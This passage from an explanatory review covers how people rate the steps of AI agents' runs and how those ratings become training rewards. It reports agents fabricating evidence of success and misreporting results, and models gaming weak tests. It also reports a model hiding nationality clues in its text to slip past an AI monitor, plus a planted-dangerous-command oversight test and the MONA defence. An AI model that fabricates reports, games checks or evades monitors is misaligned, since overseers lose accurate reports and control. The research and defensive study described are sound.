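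This order should protect the first label, but the second can still move towards the model's, so both are worth saving. A large project could instead withhold the drafts on a random sample of runs, which takes less work. If annotators agreed with the model on 60% of steps in that sample and 70% elsewhere, the 60% would be the baseline that Fan and colleagues' argument lacks. Planting wrong drafts in another sample, as Beck and colleagues did, would show which errors annotators miss.

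### The agent's own account

A text agent's log mixes evidence of what happened with the agent's explanation of it, which can be wrong. In one Trajel run, an agent had to look for unusual readings from a chiller. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent reported anomalies in its final summary. An annotator who read only the summary would probably have approved the run.

Explanations may be least reliable when a run is going badly. In *Failure as a Process*, agents backed a claim of success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs. Most of the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered.

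In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how people deal with such accounts. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who judged whether the agent's answers were right. They didn't rate individual steps, so the results apply to step ratings only indirectly.

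In the first study, people used the agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza or working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only half of those participants noticed.

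The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

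The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because the agent can follow it and still misread a page or invent a number. The same reasoning could lead an annotator to approve a bad step because it fits the plan.

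For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants checked answers with both the new interface and the standard log. Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the results, and a value of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

| Measure | Standard log | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
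|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds per answer, when people found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Seconds per answer, all answers | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The reported averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because people accepted all 24 correct answers, compared with 22 with the standard log. They also found errors somewhat faster with the new interface, but were more confident when they missed one. Only the difference in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

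The new interface also relied on the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. It would be better to base the ticks on evidence outside the log, such as the actual contents of the cart or a test result.

For step ratings, the interface could show only the command and its output until the annotator has rated the step, then reveal the agent's explanation. This is similar to delaying a model's draft, but some commands make little sense without the reason for them. Participants in the second study also felt lost when the checklist separated the result from the process that produced it. A list of the agent's assumptions is a reasonable compromise. Participants liked it, and some used it to find errors, although it hasn't been shown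 to improve accuracy by itself.

### The known ending

People who know how something turned out tend to believe it was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. They may also judge a decision by its result.

One run in *Failure as a Process* shows how hard hindsight bias is to avoid. At step 2, a coding agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent spent the next 20 steps building a website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23. Someone who has read that message can see that the agent should have checked its location at step 2. But a successful change of folder usually prints nothing either, so an annotator reading the log for the first time could easily have approved the step.

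The study's labels depend by design on how each run ended. The researchers define the decisive error as the one that determined the failure, and identify it from the whole run. In another run, the agent might repair the same mistake, and 71% of the successful runs contained at least one mistake that the agent later repaired. The labels help explain failures, but they aren't a fair test of whether somebody watching at the time should have intervened.

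To test how much was visible without the ending, the researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether it had already passed the point from which the agent never recovered. The model caught 18.2% of the cases that had when it was given just the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. The gap between these results and the full set of hindsight labels doesn't measure human hindsight bias, because the monitor was a model and recognition delay meant that some errors had left no evidence yet.

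Hiding the later steps protects annotators from hindsight bias, but it can also hide evidence they need, such as the failed tests that reveal the harm done at step 12 of the 40-step coding run.

Whether annotators should see later steps depends on what the label is for. They should not see them when judging whether the agent acted sensibly on what it knew, or whether a live monitor should have raised an alarm. They do need to see them to identify which step caused the failure.

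Some context helps without revealing the outcome. Giving the monitor the task's requirements raised its detection of ignored requirements from 3% to 22%, while false alarms on the early parts of successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%. Human annotators would probably benefit too, but that study didn't test this. An official solution is riskier, because annotators can compare it with the agent's answer and learn whether the run succeeded. Fan and colleagues gave their annotators official solutions, so some of the difference they found between steps in successful and failed runs could come from the annotators knowing the result.

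When a project needs ratings made both with and without knowledge of the outcome, annotators can rate each step with the later steps hidden, then read to the end and rate each step again. The ratings without the outcome have to come first because annotators can't forget an ending they have seen. If the second rating of a step is lower, the annotator may have learned something new about the step or may be judging it unfairly in hindsight.

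An experiment could separate these two causes. Developers can restart many software agents from a saved point, so they could produce a successful and a failed ending to the same first 20 steps. They could show each version to a different group and ask both whether step 12 was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Suppose 55% of the people who saw the failure called it a mistake, compared with 30% of those who saw the success. Both groups would have judged the same step after the same history, so the 25-percentage-point difference would come from the ending.

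## Fatigue and drift over long sessions

An annotator who has seen no draft labels and doesn't know how a run ended may still rate differently in the third hour than in the first. They might give fewer ratings, miss more errors, or judge the same behaviour by a different standard. These changes need different remedies. An annotator who rates less often may be satisfied with the agent rather than tired, and if their standard has changed because the agent improved, rest won't change it back.

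### Why trainers give less feedback

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared four ways of training agents with TAMER, with and without facial expressions and a competitive element. In all four, the frequency of feedback rose early in training and then fell steeply.

The fall in feedback could be due to the trainer's tiredness or the agent's success. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends that trainers praise a good action less and less once the agent has adopted it, partly because this reduces their workload. Trainers may also leave before the agent has finished learning. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), earlier algorithms learned less well when feedback was cut off partway through. Silence alone doesn't show whether a trainer is tired, satisfied or no longer there.

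*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to keep trainers involved. Over a week, 51 people trained Tetris-playing agents as often as they liked. Sixteen used the ordinary screen, 16 also saw a chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move. The first three columns of figures compare each group's average with that of the group using the ordinary screen.

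| Display | Feedback | Training steps | Feedback per step | Final lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 927 |
| Performance | 2.65 | 6.65 | 0.40 | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 4.90 | 3.74 | 1.31 | 645 |

The uncertainty display drew the most feedback, but the agents trained with it had the lowest average score. Neither group's score differed significantly from the ordinary group's, so the experiment doesn't prove that the display did harm, but nearly five times as much feedback brought no detectable improvement.

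The way the software calculated uncertainty may explain this:

uncertainty = 0.55 × *d*₁ + 0.30 × *d*₂ + 0.15 × *d*₃

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards that the trainer has already rated. If the distances are 1, 2 and 4, the uncertainty is 1.75. Once the trainer rates the current board, it becomes its own closest match. The distances become 0, 1 and 2, and the uncertainty falls to 0.60 whether the rating was right or wrong.

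Trainers could therefore shrink the bar on the chart without teaching the agent anything useful. Li and colleagues found that trainers who saw this chart rated a wider range of boards, including many with pieces piled up in the middle, and rating those probably did little to help the agent. Trainers who concentrated their feedback on a narrower range trained better agents. An annotation project that pays or praises people for the number of labels they produce could create a similar problem.

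*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used artificial trainers to vary the quantity and consistency of advice separately. More frequent advice didn't necessarily help, but more consistent advice made an important difference. The number of ratings can show that an annotator has stopped working, but is a poor measure of how well they are judging.

### How soon people miss rare events

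*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a clock-like device with a pointer that moved in small jumps, about one a second, and people had to report its occasional double jumps. Sessions typically lasted two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. Radar operators lost about 10% to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes.

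Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long task the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of the decline occurs within the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

Its size depends on what researchers measure. People may become less able to tell a signal from its background, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers separate these changes with a measure of sensitivity:

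*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals a person reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-signals they report. *z* converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. The table gives invented figures for an annotator looking for errors.

| | Errors reported | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
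| Later, if only stricter | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| Later, if less sensitive | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |

An annotator who has come to need more evidence before flagging a step may still notice suspicious ones, so asking for a confidence rating with every label could recover some of the missed errors. The ratings would help less if the annotator can no longer tell errors from correct steps.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this question. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found an average fall in sensitivity of 0.71, which is measured against the leftover variation in each study's results and isn't a percentage. An earlier review found a fall of around 20% in the studies where the fall was statistically significant.

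Some of these declines in sensitivity may be illusory. If an observer already makes almost no false alarms, that rate can't fall much further, so becoming stricter about what counts as a signal can look like losing sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept this objection but think it goes too far to conclude that sensitivity never declines. The evidence that people become stricter is more consistent than the evidence that they lose sensitivity. One explanation is that people expect too many signals at first and then learn how rare signals are, which could easily happen to someone watching a competent agent.

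### What applies to watching an agent

Watching a long run live is much like the clock test, since errors can be rare, with long waits between them, and the evidence may scroll off the screen. An annotator working from a log can pause and reread, and the content has meaning, which may hold their interest. The error also stays on the page, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals remain visible. But when detection does decline, it tends to do so sooner in harder tasks, and reading code is much harder than watching a pointer. The clock results therefore don't provide a safe time limit for log annotation.

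No published study appears to have directly measured fatigue in people who label long software-agent trajectories step by step. Disagreement between annotators is a poor substitute, because fresh annotators also disagree about ambiguous runs. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step that caused each failure. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Fatigue could have contributed to this disagreement.

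The closest labelling evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, that implies a fall in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%.

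The students' average streak of identical labels also grew, from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But randomly ordered tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels would produce streaks of about 1.6, so a modest change in the mix could explain much of the increase. Working speed had no meaningful association with agreement.

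The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last person's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three people labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. The later batches also had the longest gaps and overlapped with exams and deadlines, so the cause is unclear. The work took more than two months, so the results are more relevant to drift over a project than to fatigue in one sitting.

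### Habit or justified trust?

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, so their users judge individual steps. These decisions are narrower than step labels because they concern whether an action is acceptable, not whether it makes progress. But they provide much more data on how people's attention changes.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they are willing to object when a decision seems worth their attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of testers blocked. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

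Fatigue or habit could explain why the share of testers who caught a dangerous command fell from 17% to 5%, but most testers missed it even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic published the results to support its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

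Users' own accounts also suggest that habit matters. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) and found that 33.6% had become less careful with permission requests over time, though 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another coding-agent company, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts, but they give no figures.

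*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned off approval prompts. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how much turning off prompts raises the risk.

A more favourable explanation for reduced checking is that experienced users may check less at each step and intervene when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

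That is reasonable evidence that some of the trust was justified, though people who stay for 750 sessions are probably more satisfied than those who leave. An interruption also doesn't always mean the user caught an error. In a sample of interruptions that Claude classified, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

Approval rates alone can't show whether a user approves actions out of trust or habit. The table shows an invented case in which a user reviews 1,000 actions and never rejects a harmless one.

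| | Harmful actions | Share caught | Total approved | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80% | 920 | 20 |
| Later, if the agent improves | 20 | 80% | 984 | 4 |
| Later, if the user stops reading | 100 | 16% | 984 | 84 |

The approval rate rises to 98.4% in both later cases, but the user who has stopped reading approves 21 times as many harmful actions. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to plant known errors or audit a sample of approved actions.

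### Pref-GUIDE and shifting standards

An attentive annotator's standard can also change. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused data from GUIDE, an earlier training system. Fifty people had watched agents learn three games, for five or ten minutes per game, and scored the agents live from −1 to 1. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration at first and penalise it later, when they expect the agent to head for its goal. They found that very similar moments often received very different scores, especially in the two longer games.

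Random error and reaction delay could produce the same pattern. A shifting standard isn't always a mistake, because an action's advantage falls once it becomes routine for the agent. But a reward model trained on the raw scores wrongly treats them all as being on one scale.

Suppose an annotator gives exploring 0.6 and standing still 0.2 early in training, then gives them 0.0 and −0.4 later. The raw scores rank early standing still (0.2) above later exploring (0.0), even though the annotator prefers exploring by the same 0.4 margin in both periods.

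Pref-GUIDE uses only such local comparisons. It compares every pair among ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds. This gives 45 comparisons, which add training examples without adding human judgments. The higher score wins unless the two differ by less than 5% of the range, which counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from the wins and ties.

In a second version, the software trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people, and all 50 models vote on each pair. The training label reflects the size of the majority, so a narrow majority counts for less than a unanimous vote.

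Ji and Chen tested agents that kept training for 15 or 50 minutes after the human feedback ended. They report the gains in charts, without exact numbers.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparisons within five seconds | Beat GUIDE in all three games with feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, but fell slightly below it in one game with all 50 |
| Ties for small differences | Removing them noticeably lowered performance |
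| Voting across 50 people | Best results in all three games, and better than expert-written rewards in the two games that had them |

The local comparisons take little extra work because they reuse existing scores. Voting needs many annotators, and it can't correct a shift that they all share. Neither change fixes reaction delay, since a rating that arrives three seconds late can reverse a comparison within a five-second window. The sessions were too short to show what happens after hours of work. For a text agent, five seconds might not cover one step, so a developer would have to compare neighbouring steps that an annotator rated in the same sitting.

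### Breaks, check items and rotation

Breaks have the strongest evidence as a remedy for the decline. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove it, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. A limit of 20 to 30 minutes is therefore a sensible starting point for live rating. Log annotation has no comparable tested limit. Mao and colleagues' annotators worked eight-hour shifts, far longer than the clock tests.

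Rotating annotators would limit how long each person watches, but direct evidence that it improves step labels is hard to find. A new annotator who took over at step 20 of the 40-step coding run would also need to know about the edit at step 12 to understand why the tests failed at step 31. Changing annotators between runs avoids this problem. The tweet study also gives some reason to have different annotators label the same run at around the same time.

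Check items can show whether a session is too long. Planted errors measure how many mistakes annotators catch, and repeated steps show whether their standard has moved, provided they don't remember their first rating. Telling annotators how they did on the planted errors may also help, since Mackworth found that feedback reduced the decline in performance.

However, planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, the share of displays containing a target ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Frequent planted errors may therefore make an annotator look more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

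A reliable check also needs more planted errors than one person is likely to see in a session. A project would need about 80 early in its sessions and 80 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. It could get enough by placing errors at random times and pooling results from many annotators. The pooled results would show whether sessions were generally too long, but not which annotator needed a break.

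## Turning ratings into a training signal, and how agents exploit it

Even accurate ratings can train the wrong behaviour if the training algorithm treats them as the wrong kind of quantity. When an annotator rates a step +1, the algorithm could add that to a total for the agent to maximise, treat it as a judgement of that action, or treat it as a comparison with the agent's usual behaviour.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) reviews algorithms of all these kinds. Their success depends heavily on whether people give the type of feedback the algorithm assumes. Some trainers mostly reward correct actions, others mostly punish mistakes, and some do little of either. Silence can mean approval or disapproval. In one experiment, researchers told trainers which of the two the agent would take it to mean, and agents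 performed well only if their software interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told.

### The same step, praised and punished

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm that treats feedback as a comparison between the agent's action and its usual behaviour. James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which also reports an experiment on how people give feedback.

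Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones, but the researchers had scripted every move. In its first two attempts, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the long way round. Participants rated each move on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise. The table shows their ratings for the first move of the third attempt, which was the same for every dog.

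| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the move | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People clearly took the dog's past into account, but advantage describes their ratings only roughly. The "alright" dog repeated its usual route, so its advantage was zero, yet it got the lowest average rating. Participants may have been punishing it for failing to improve, though the difference between its ratings and the "good" dog's wasn't statistically significant.

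### How COACH learns

If ratings do follow advantage, a trainer can praise an action and later punish it without being inconsistent. For example, three actions might lead to success 20%, 50% and 90% of the time. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The middle action's advantage falls to about 0.50 − 0.90 = −0.40 once the agent nearly always takes the best action.

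COACH uses each rating directly to make the action more or less likely:

change in *θ* = *α* × *f* × ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) ÷ *π*(*s*, *a*)

Here *f* is the rating, and *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The agent's adjustable settings are *θ*, and *α* controls how far they move each time. The gradient ∇*π* gives the direction to move *θ* to make the action more likely. Dividing by *π* stops common actions from gaining extra weight just because the agent takes them often.

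Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and has a single adjustable setting, *θ*. A common formula for the probability of choosing the first action is *π* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*θ*). If both actions start at 50% and the step size *α* is 1, a rating of +1 raises the chosen action's probability to 62%, and a rating of −1 lowers it to 38%. When the annotator gives no rating, it counts as zero and the probabilities stay the same.

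In the actor-critic methods that COACH adapts, a second model called the critic estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. If the person's ratings equal the true advantage on average, the updates lead to behaviour that no small adjustment would improve. However, giving such ratings requires knowing how the agent usually behaves, which the person can only estimate by watching it.

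The researchers also built a version for fast-moving robots. It credits each rating to the decision made 0.2 seconds earlier and gives progressively less credit to the decisions before that. For an ordinary rating of +1 or −1, the credit halves with about every 0.45 seconds further back. For a strong reward of +4, it takes nearly four minutes to halve, so a trainer can reward a long sequence of actions at once.

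One of the researchers used this version to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, which learns to predict the rating itself, the robot learned three simple behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons. In one test with TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball. One more reward for staying then made it drive forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large rating for staying, and the smaller reward pulled that prediction below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive rating makes the rated action more likely. The comparison probably favours COACH, though, because the trainer had helped design it and used training strategies that suit it.

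### Which algorithm fails under which feedback

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares four algorithms under three kinds of feedback. With reward feedback, the trainer rates only how desirable the immediate result is. With policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action matches their intended plan and 0 otherwise. With advantage feedback, the trainer compares the action with the agent's current behaviour.

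Their smallest example starts with a choice between left and right. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so left is worth 4 + 10*γ* and right is worth 10. Left is better if *γ* is above 0.6.

If *γ* is 0.9, left is worth 13 and is the correct choice. TAMER takes whichever action has the higher predicted rating, so its choice depends on the kind of feedback:

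| Feedback on the first move | Left | Right | TAMER's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4 | 10 | Right (wrong) |
| Policy | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Advantage, if the agent has been choosing at random | 1.5 | −1.5 | Left |

The original COACH makes the opposite mistake under reward feedback because it omits the discount factor. If *γ* is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is better, but COACH values left at 14 and chooses it. Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, corrects this by multiplying the update at step *t* by *γ*^*t*.

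| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Fails | Works with enough exploration | Uncertain |
| Original COACH | Can fail if later rewards count less | Can fail for the same reason | Should converge |
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | No proof |

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates long-term value from immediate rewards. It has not been proven to work with advantage feedback, because the ratings change whenever the agent's behaviour does. In a test on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, Q-learning and E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with reward feedback and struggled with advantage feedback, though Shah and colleagues note that it has handled advantage feedback well in other experiments.

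The proof for policy feedback assumes that the trainer never stops giving feedback. If the run instead ends at the goal, and each step forward is rated 1 and each step back 0, an agent three steps away earns 3 by going straight there but could earn 20 by stepping forward and back for 40 steps. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, going back and forth earns 5.2 and finishing earns only 2.7. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* calls such loops "positive reward cycles" and describes them as a known result of treating human feedback as reward.

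### Level of progress or change in progress

A progress curve can create the same problem, depending on how a developer turns it into a reward. Cabi and colleagues used the predicted height of the curve at each moment as the reward for that moment. The alternative is to reward the change since the previous step. Write *p*(*t*) for judged progress after step *t* of a run with *T* steps:

- Level reward: total = *p*(1) + *p*(2) + … + *p*(*T*)
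- Change reward: total = [*p*(1) − *p*(0)] + [*p*(2) − *p*(1)] + … + [*p*(*T*) − *p*(*T* − 1)] = *p*(*T*) − *p*(0)

In the change reward, each value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Here is a five-step run in which the agent breaks something at step 3 and then recovers:

| Step | Judged progress | Level reward | Change reward |
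|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 (setback) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 (finished) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 1.0 |

A run with no setback that was rated 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 and then ended would earn 1.9 from the level reward, less than the run with the setback. An agent that reached 0.9 at step 3 and then did nothing for two steps would earn 3.6, the most of the three, without finishing the task. Under the change reward, both finished runs would earn 1.0 and the unfinished one would earn 0.9.

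The level reward is safer if finishing the task doesn't end the run. Cabi and colleagues' robot runs normally lasted 20 seconds whether or not the robot succeeded. If the clean run above continued to step 5 with the task finished, it would earn 3.9 and beat the idle agent. A software agent usually stops when it declares the task finished, so a level reward would encourage it to delay.

Discounting makes the total change reward depend on when judged progress changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the clean run earns 0.89, the idle run 0.813 and the run that recovered and finished 0.807. Discounting also reduces the penalty for delayed damage. If an edit raises judged progress by 0.4 now and the damage lowers it by 0.4 ten steps later, the later loss counts as only 0.14, so the agent keeps a net gain of 0.26 for work that achieved nothing. Calculating each reward as *γp*(*t*) − *p*(*t* − 1)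 makes the intermediate values cancel again, so the total depends only on the start, the end and the length of the run.

The change reward can still help distinguish steps in runs that earn the same total. Cao and colleagues tested this on their two assembly tasks by collecting 12 new successful runs for each and training robots to imitate them. Giving more weight to steps that advanced the task more raised success from 50% to 75% for the toy airplane and from 42% to 67% for the toy car. An outcome label couldn't have provided those weights, since all the new runs had succeeded. But each percentage comes from only 12 trials, so each gain amounts to three extra successes and could be due to chance.

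### What errors in the curve do

Some errors harm one kind of reward much more than the other. If an annotator rates every step 0.1 too high, including the starting state, a level reward adds an extra 0.1 per step, which favours longer runs. The error cancels in a change reward.

A single mistake has a different effect. If the annotator rates step 3 too high by 0.2, the level reward for that step is 0.2 too high. The change reward is 0.2 too high at step 3 and 0.2 too low at step 4. These two errors cancel in the total, but step 4 gets a lower reward because of a mistake in rating step 3. An error in the final rating doesn't cancel, so the end of a run needs the most careful checking.

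Change rewards are also more sensitive to random error. If each rating is typically off by 0.05, the difference between two independent ratings is typically off by about 0.07. Average progress over 40 steps is only 0.025 per step, so the error in a single change would be nearly three times the progress it is supposed to measure. Averaging over many runs would reduce this error. Calculating the change over several steps also helps, but makes it harder to tell which steps mattered.

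Errors from recognition delay can discourage an agent from checking its work. In the 40-step coding run, the live annotator judged the task 80% complete at step 30, then only 45% complete when the tests exposed the broken helper function. An agent that stopped at step 30 would keep a total reward of 0.80. If it ran the tests, it would end at 1.00 if it could repair the damage and at 0.45 if it couldn't. Testing would raise its expected reward only if the chance of a repair were above about 64%. If an annotator reduced the score for leaving the tests unrun, the agent would have less reason to avoid them.

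### Exploiting a learned reward

A reward model that is accurate on average can still train bad behaviour, because training favours whatever scores highest. For example, a model might score 98 of 100 possible behaviours correctly, with the best of them at 0.8, but give the other two 0.9 even though they are useless. An agent that tries all 100 will settle on one of the two useless behaviours.

The sketch-trained robots had this problem. Cabi and colleagues call high predicted rewards for behaviour nobody wanted "delusions". Robots often exploited them in early rounds, when annotators hadn't yet sketched enough kinds of behaviour. An annotator then sketched some of the recordings in which this happened, and the team retrained the reward model and used it to train a new agent. The team typically repeated this two or three times before they were satisfied with the predicted rewards.

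On the stacking task, the robot from the first round picked up the green block but dropped it. The robot from the next round tried to stack the block, and the one from the last round succeeded. The later robots also had more training data, so the corrected rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

This repair works only if a person notices the bad behaviour. If a robot earns a high reward without lifting the block, a person can see the failure in a 20-second video. But a coding agent that has weakened a test might leave a log that looks fine, so nobody would know that those steps needed new labels.

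### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce this risk even when the overseer can't detect the bad behaviour. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. For example, an agent might write weak tests at step 5 so that poor code will pass them at step 30.

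Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward at step 30 also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible. MONA trains each step only on its own reward:

- Ordinary objective at step *i*: *r*(*i*) + *γr*(*i* + 1) + *γ*²*r*(*i* + 2) + …
- MONA objective at step *i*: immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. TAMER also ignores later ratings, but it wasn't designed to prevent reward hacking.

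#### Three experiments

In a programming experiment, a Google Gemini model first wrote tests for a task and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better.

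In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. An AI monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide clues to the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewritten text. It praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of one Welsh teacher, who should have got the loan, but warned of "very little disposable income" for an otherwise identical English teacher, who shouldn't have. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. With MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

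Both training methods used the same step rewards in these experiments, so adding step ratings to a reward for the final result didn't prevent the hacking. The hacking stopped only when the later reward no longer reinforced the earlier step.

These two tasks had only two steps each, and AI models gave the ratings. The evidence for longer runs comes from a simple grid game in which an agent is supposed to push only one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when a block goes in, but an agent can obstruct the camera's view and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA did not.

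#### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward, because it can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead.

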